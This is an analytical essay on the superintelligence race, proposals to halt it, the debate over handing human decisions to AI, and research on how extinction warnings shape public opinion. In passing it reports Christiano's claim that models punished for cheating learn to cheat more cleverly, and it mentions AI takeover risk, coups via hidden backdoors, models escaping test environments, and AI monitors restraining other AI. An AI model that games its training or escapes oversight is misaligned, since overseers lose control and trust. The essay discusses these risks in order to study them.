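Suppose p is 80 percent and c is 30 percent. If the rival's launch is just as likely to go well, any improvement in safety is worth waiting for. If the rival is less careful and q is 70 percent, a year of safety work has to add about 4 percentage points to be worth the delay. But a government that believes the dominance doctrine may consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which makes q zero. Safety work would have to add 34 points, but the chance of success can rise by only 20. The government therefore launches at once and accepts a one in five chance of disaster. Its rival can reason in the same way, so each has grounds to expect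 the other to hurry.

People who accept the extinction doctrine have no such reason to race, because they expect both sides to lose control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made this point in September 2026. According to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), he asked whether he should envy another country for building machines sooner if it could not control them either.

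Fast progress is also not enough for the dominance doctrine to work. Suppose that once AI does the research, each side's AI doubles in ability every three months. A leader who is six months ahead then stays four times as capable as its rival. The ratio grows only if the doubling time keeps shortening or the leader holds the rival back. Even a much larger lead might not let it disarm a nuclear power, since a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

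Citizens of a democracy should not assume that they would benefit if their country won the race to superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the superintelligence, perhaps through a hidden backdoor, takes over the government that funded it.

Some people who worry about existential risk want a single powerful actor to guide humanity past the danger. In Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill objects that people who gain total power are often cruel, and that nobody is left to challenge their mistakes. He prefers a coalition of democracies. If each of four members had an independent 20 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all four doing so would be about 1 in 600. But authoritarianism can spread from one country to another, so the actual risk would be higher.

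### The case for a halt

Some critics of the race want to stop it altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

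An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI experiments, but the pause never happened. The 2025 statement set conditions instead of a date, so the ban would not expire before the work was finished. It also gave the public a say, which a calculation of life expectancy does not. Its weakness is that it didn't define "broad" agreement. If a quarter of experts always thought superintelligence too dangerous, governments would have to decide whether the ban should last forever.

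Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters most. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He argues that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

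Bostrom would save most of the delay for the end. He is probably right that a month spent testing a finished system teaches more than a month spent testing its predecessor. But his plan requires developers to stop when the system is most valuable and their rivals are closest behind. If they have never agreed on a pause or inspected one another's data centers, they are unlikely to manage either then. Slowing down earlier would give them practice, even if each month of delay improved safety less.

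Many people who build AI want someone else to make slowing down possible. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI if it begins to advance beyond human control. In September Pachocki called racing ahead at all costs absurd, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI says its own pause that month came "at a real competitive cost", and uses this to argue for standards that bind every company. But Exame reports that President Trump dismissed the existential risk and said his priority was staying ahead of China.

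### How a halt could fail

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a narrower measure, a moratorium on new data centers until the United States has strong safeguards. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) argues that this would give the country's rivals a dangerous advantage. It also cites an 1889 cartoon of a lineman electrocuted in a tangle of wires, and says it was good that nobody banned electricity. The comparison is weak, because electricity killed people a few at a time and engineers could learn from each accident. The argument about rivals is better, but it assumes that those rivals could control the AI they built.

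Bostrom lists many other ways a halt could go wrong. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. If the halt came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to halt again later, when a halt would help more. Enforcement might require powers that a government could use to oppress its citizens.

A ban on training new models would also leave chipmakers free to continue. If the computing power available for AI grew 2.5-fold a year, developers would have nearly 16 times as much after a three-year halt, and AI might then improve in a sudden jump. Including chips in the ban would prevent this, but it would make the enforcers more powerful.

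A temporary halt could become permanent without anyone planning it if the people in charge are always healthy enough to expect several more decades of life. Each group would gain by waiting a little longer for safer AI, and when its members grew old, a younger group with the same reason for delay would replace them.

Bostrom thinks the pause with the fewest of these problems is one in which the leading company uses up its lead on safety work. It needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any lead is now only a few months. If the United States and China were level, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centers were idle.

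These objections are strongest against a loose national halt, which rivals could ignore, and a strict global one, which might never end. A fixed-term suspension partly avoids both problems, but it helps only if developers know what they need to learn before it ends.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Even if developers never lose control of AI, people could choose to give it up. On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it could do so safely. Mills attributed this to people familiar with internal discussions.

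The article also collected remarks by Amodei, who had told The New York Times that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to people, and had argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. Mills noted that Amodei had also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

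Two rivals had already criticized the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), he had also called giving up all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch".

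Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mowshowitz quotes the reply in full in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). Amodei doubts the claim, made by supporters of autocracy since ancient times, that autocracy makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He says that even if the claim were true, people should not give up self-government for efficiency, and that the same argument applies to government by AI.

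He separated governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he often wants AI to do more. Even there he sees a case for limits. He doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, and he thinks society may want to slow some uses of AI that destroy jobs. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Five days later, OpenAI published a proposal for limits on superintelligence, which answers part of that complaint.

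Most of the evidence in the first article does not show that Amodei wants AI to govern. Letting a machine drive is very different from letting it choose the speed limit. Mowshowitz also finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. What some employees believe can't be inferred from Amodei's opinions.

His distinction is much less clear for decisions that are both tasks and acts of government. An AI that sets interest rates does a technical job, but it also influences who can afford a house. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei himself suggested, as one possibility among several, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Those judgments might derive from human values, but a machine that decides what everyone earns still has a large share of political power, whatever its official role.

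Mowshowitz argues that no AI company has a workable plan for building superintelligence and keeping people in charge, so the only acceptable way to avoid handing over control is not to build it. He discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's alternative, in which people use well-aligned AI to monitor and restrain other AI. This works only if AI improves slowly enough for the monitors to keep up, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to limit the pace.

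### Why a handover can look inevitable

The employee who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to a handover began by saying that nobody could stop superintelligence "at this point". He added that rule by AI was still much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. His argument assumes that superintelligence is coming and that once it exists it will be in charge. The second assumption is fairly plausible if a machine is better than people at everything and nothing restrains it. The first depends on what companies and governments do over the next few years.

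The endpoint framing starts from a world that already contains an unrestrained superintelligence. Only a few outcomes are left to compare at that point, and benevolent rule may well be the best of them. Of the three framings, this one makes a handover of control look most inevitable, because it treats the decisions that lead to it as already made when people can still choose differently.

Ball describes a more gradual route in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that gives his own views, not the company's. Like Kulveit and his colleagues, he argues that competition could push owners to let AI run their firms, until people no longer control commerce. MacAskill also expects people to hand over more of their decisions as they come to trust AI advisers over several years.

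This version fits the transition framing, and it is the better argument because it explains why people who oppose a handover might still bring one about. It also shows where they could intervene. Suppose a bank that requires human approval for large loans loses customers to one that doesn't. A law requiring human approval at every bank would remove that disadvantage, much as safety laws stop factories from competing by taking the guards off their machines.

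No such law binds competing countries, so they would have to agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them.

In the threshold framing, a handover is a single decision that people could refuse at the time. That makes a handover seem easier to avoid than it may be, because it could also happen gradually, through small steps that officials could each truthfully describe as automating a task.

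## What these stories do to public opinion

Whether people would refuse to hand decisions to AI depends partly on what they believe is happening. Researchers have tested how audiences react to warnings of extinction, and a few have tested hopeful messages. They know much less about how people react to descriptions of AI as a transition or a threshold.

### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

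Critics often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars, who thought the dominant stories about AI distract and mislead the public. The interviews are evidence of what experts believe about audiences, but they don't show how audiences react.

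*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the complaint with three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. The two political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterward.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

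The table compares people who read the catastrophe headlines with the control group.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | First | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.31 on a 10-point scale | 0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | First | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | Below 0.01 |
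| | Third | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | 0.22 |
| | Third | +0.14 on a 10-point scale | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. With 69 registered hypotheses, three or four p-values would fall below the usual cutoff of 0.05 by chance alone, so the researchers adjusted the values upward.

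The catastrophe headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Only one of the seven estimates for present harms is negative. It falls just short of statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The two estimates for impact average to a fall of about 0.15 points out of 10, so the headlines could distract people slightly from present harms, but a large distraction is unlikely.

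People also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely. Yet they rated the impact of both about the same. They are unlikely to think human extinction is no worse than misinformation, so the impact scale may not measure how bad people think an outcome would be.

The participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterward, whereas real audiences hear such stories for years. The researchers offered a petition in their earlier work, but their test of distraction relies on ratings rather than behavior. Ratings also involve no trade-off, since a person can give both dangers a 10, while a parliament that spends a month on one has less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show whether talk of catastrophe affects funding and regulators'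 attention.

### Whether extinction warnings move people to act

Even if extinction warnings don't distract people, they may not persuade anyone to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the Centre for Future Generations and two partner organizations, argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

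This method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them persuades anyone. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 still has to call one the least persuasive. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner might say about a theme, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

People can also be wrong about what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a climate study in which people said they would prefer gentle, polite messages. When researchers tested the messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones worked better.

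Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why messages about extinction did poorly: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects. The first reason fits their own evidence badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also involve death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk, and the AI stories that drew the most public interest were about teenagers who had killed themselves. The third reason fits better, because parents can easily imagine losing a child.

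The advice goes beyond the survey's findings. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as compulsory safety testing and independent audits. They concede that campaigns might achieve only age limits for chatbots. Even a strict audit might not help much if it covers the wrong danger, since checking how a chatbot talks to lonely teenagers won't reveal whether a model can escape its test environment.

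Social Change Lab, a British research group, came closer to measuring action in a March 2026 trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that, on an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

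The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index is relative, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers acted. The petition figure covers everyone, not just those who read about extinction. Still, extinction came last in both the British trial and the American survey, which used different methods, and that is decent evidence that it is a weak message for the average person.

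A campaign may not need to persuade the average person. Suppose an extinction warning has no effect on nearly everyone but persuades one adult in 10,000 to volunteer. In a country with 55 million adults, that would produce 5,500 volunteers, yet a trial with 3,467 participants would probably include none of them.

Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that in 2026, volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, doubled to about 100 a week after the attack on Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week that researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning may explain some of that increase, but PauseAI also held protests in three cities that week.

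AI protests remain small. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that about 300 people attended a London protest in February 2026 at its peak, up from a few dozen at PauseAI's protest the previous summer. The LessWrong post contrasts this turnout with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against one data center in Pennsylvania, but signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The London turnout is also an imperfect measure of the extinction message's appeal, since many people had come about jobs, art or democracy.

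Longer arguments may have larger effects than headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. Those who knew least about the subject tended to change their estimates most. However, the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study.

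### Fear, hope and fatalism

A warning could also backfire by convincing people that nothing they do matters. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives an economic reason to expect this. People who care about their children have a reason to invest in a future they won't live to see, but extinction would leave nobody to benefit. With a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, the chance that anyone will be alive in 50 years is only about 60 percent. In the model, a higher risk makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to pay for prevention.

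This is a theory about people who plan consistently, and it includes no experiment on people who read the news. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach and colleagues measured whether their messages left people feeling powerless. People can also respond by taking action. *Pull the plug* includes an interview with Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who said it was easy to fall into thinking it was too late. She had joined a protest group and wanted to show others that they could act.

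Optimistic messages about AI can reduce support for regulating it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Those who read about AI's environmental benefits became more optimistic about its environmental impact, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidize the technology. Negative messages increased support for regulation. Promises of abundance or very long life might have a similar effect to the positive messages, but they are much bigger, and people may not believe them.

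Focus groups provide the closest thing to a test of the transition framing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that both conservatives and liberals responded well to a story that began with current problems such as job losses, went on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophe. This order may have helped by making the catastrophe seem like a continuation of familiar problems. But focus groups are small, and the story might have worked equally well in another order.

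How vividly someone tells a story also matters. In an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* found that stories with an identifiable victim raised concern about AI more than statistical ones did. So extinction messages may do badly partly because they are usually abstract. A campaigner could instead describe one family's final week.

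### What polls can and cannot explain

In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

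People could answer "too fast" under any of the three framings: because they expect extinction, want more time to retrain, or fear crossing a line before anyone is ready. One respondent, the truck driver Ron Theusch, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. His poll answer can't show whether the film, the news or his work made him uneasy.

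Trends over time also make it hard to isolate the effect of these stories. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. In 2023 many people tried a chatbot for the first time, and leading AI scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Either or both could have caused the rise. The share then stayed between 50 and 52 percent through June 2026. Later warnings could still have raised concern if growing familiarity with AI offset their effect.

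Different questions also give different trends. Pew's figure rose by only two points between 2025 and 2026, but Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively poll finds* reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year. A campaigner could cite either result as proof that a message had failed or succeeded.

### The missing comparison

Experiments can separate causes that polls can't, but most experiments on AI messages compare different dangers, such as job losses and extinction, so participants read different facts as well as different stories. No published experiment seems to have presented the same facts about AI while varying only whether it was described as an endpoint, a transition or a threshold.

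A fairly simple experiment could test how these stories affect public opinion. Every participant would read that AI does a growing share of AI research, that some experts expect it to do most work by 2040, and that some fear people will permanently lose control. One version would call this the last chapter of human history, another a difficult period between two ages, and another a point humanity will cross only once. A control group would read the facts alone. The versions would need to be equally long and vivid.

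Surveys that ask only how worried people are could miss the main effect of a framing, which may be to change what people want done. Those who read about AI as a transition might favor retraining and gradual regulation. Those who read about it as a threshold might want development halted, or might want their own country to cross it first. Researchers should therefore have participants choose between policies, offer them a real petition to sign, and ask whether they think their own actions could make a difference.

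Suppose 25 percent sign the petition after one version and 30 percent after another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 1,250 people per group, or 5,000 across four groups. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants. At that rate, recruiting 5,000 would cost about $41,000. A second survey a month later would cost more, but it would show whether the effect lasted long enough to influence a vote.
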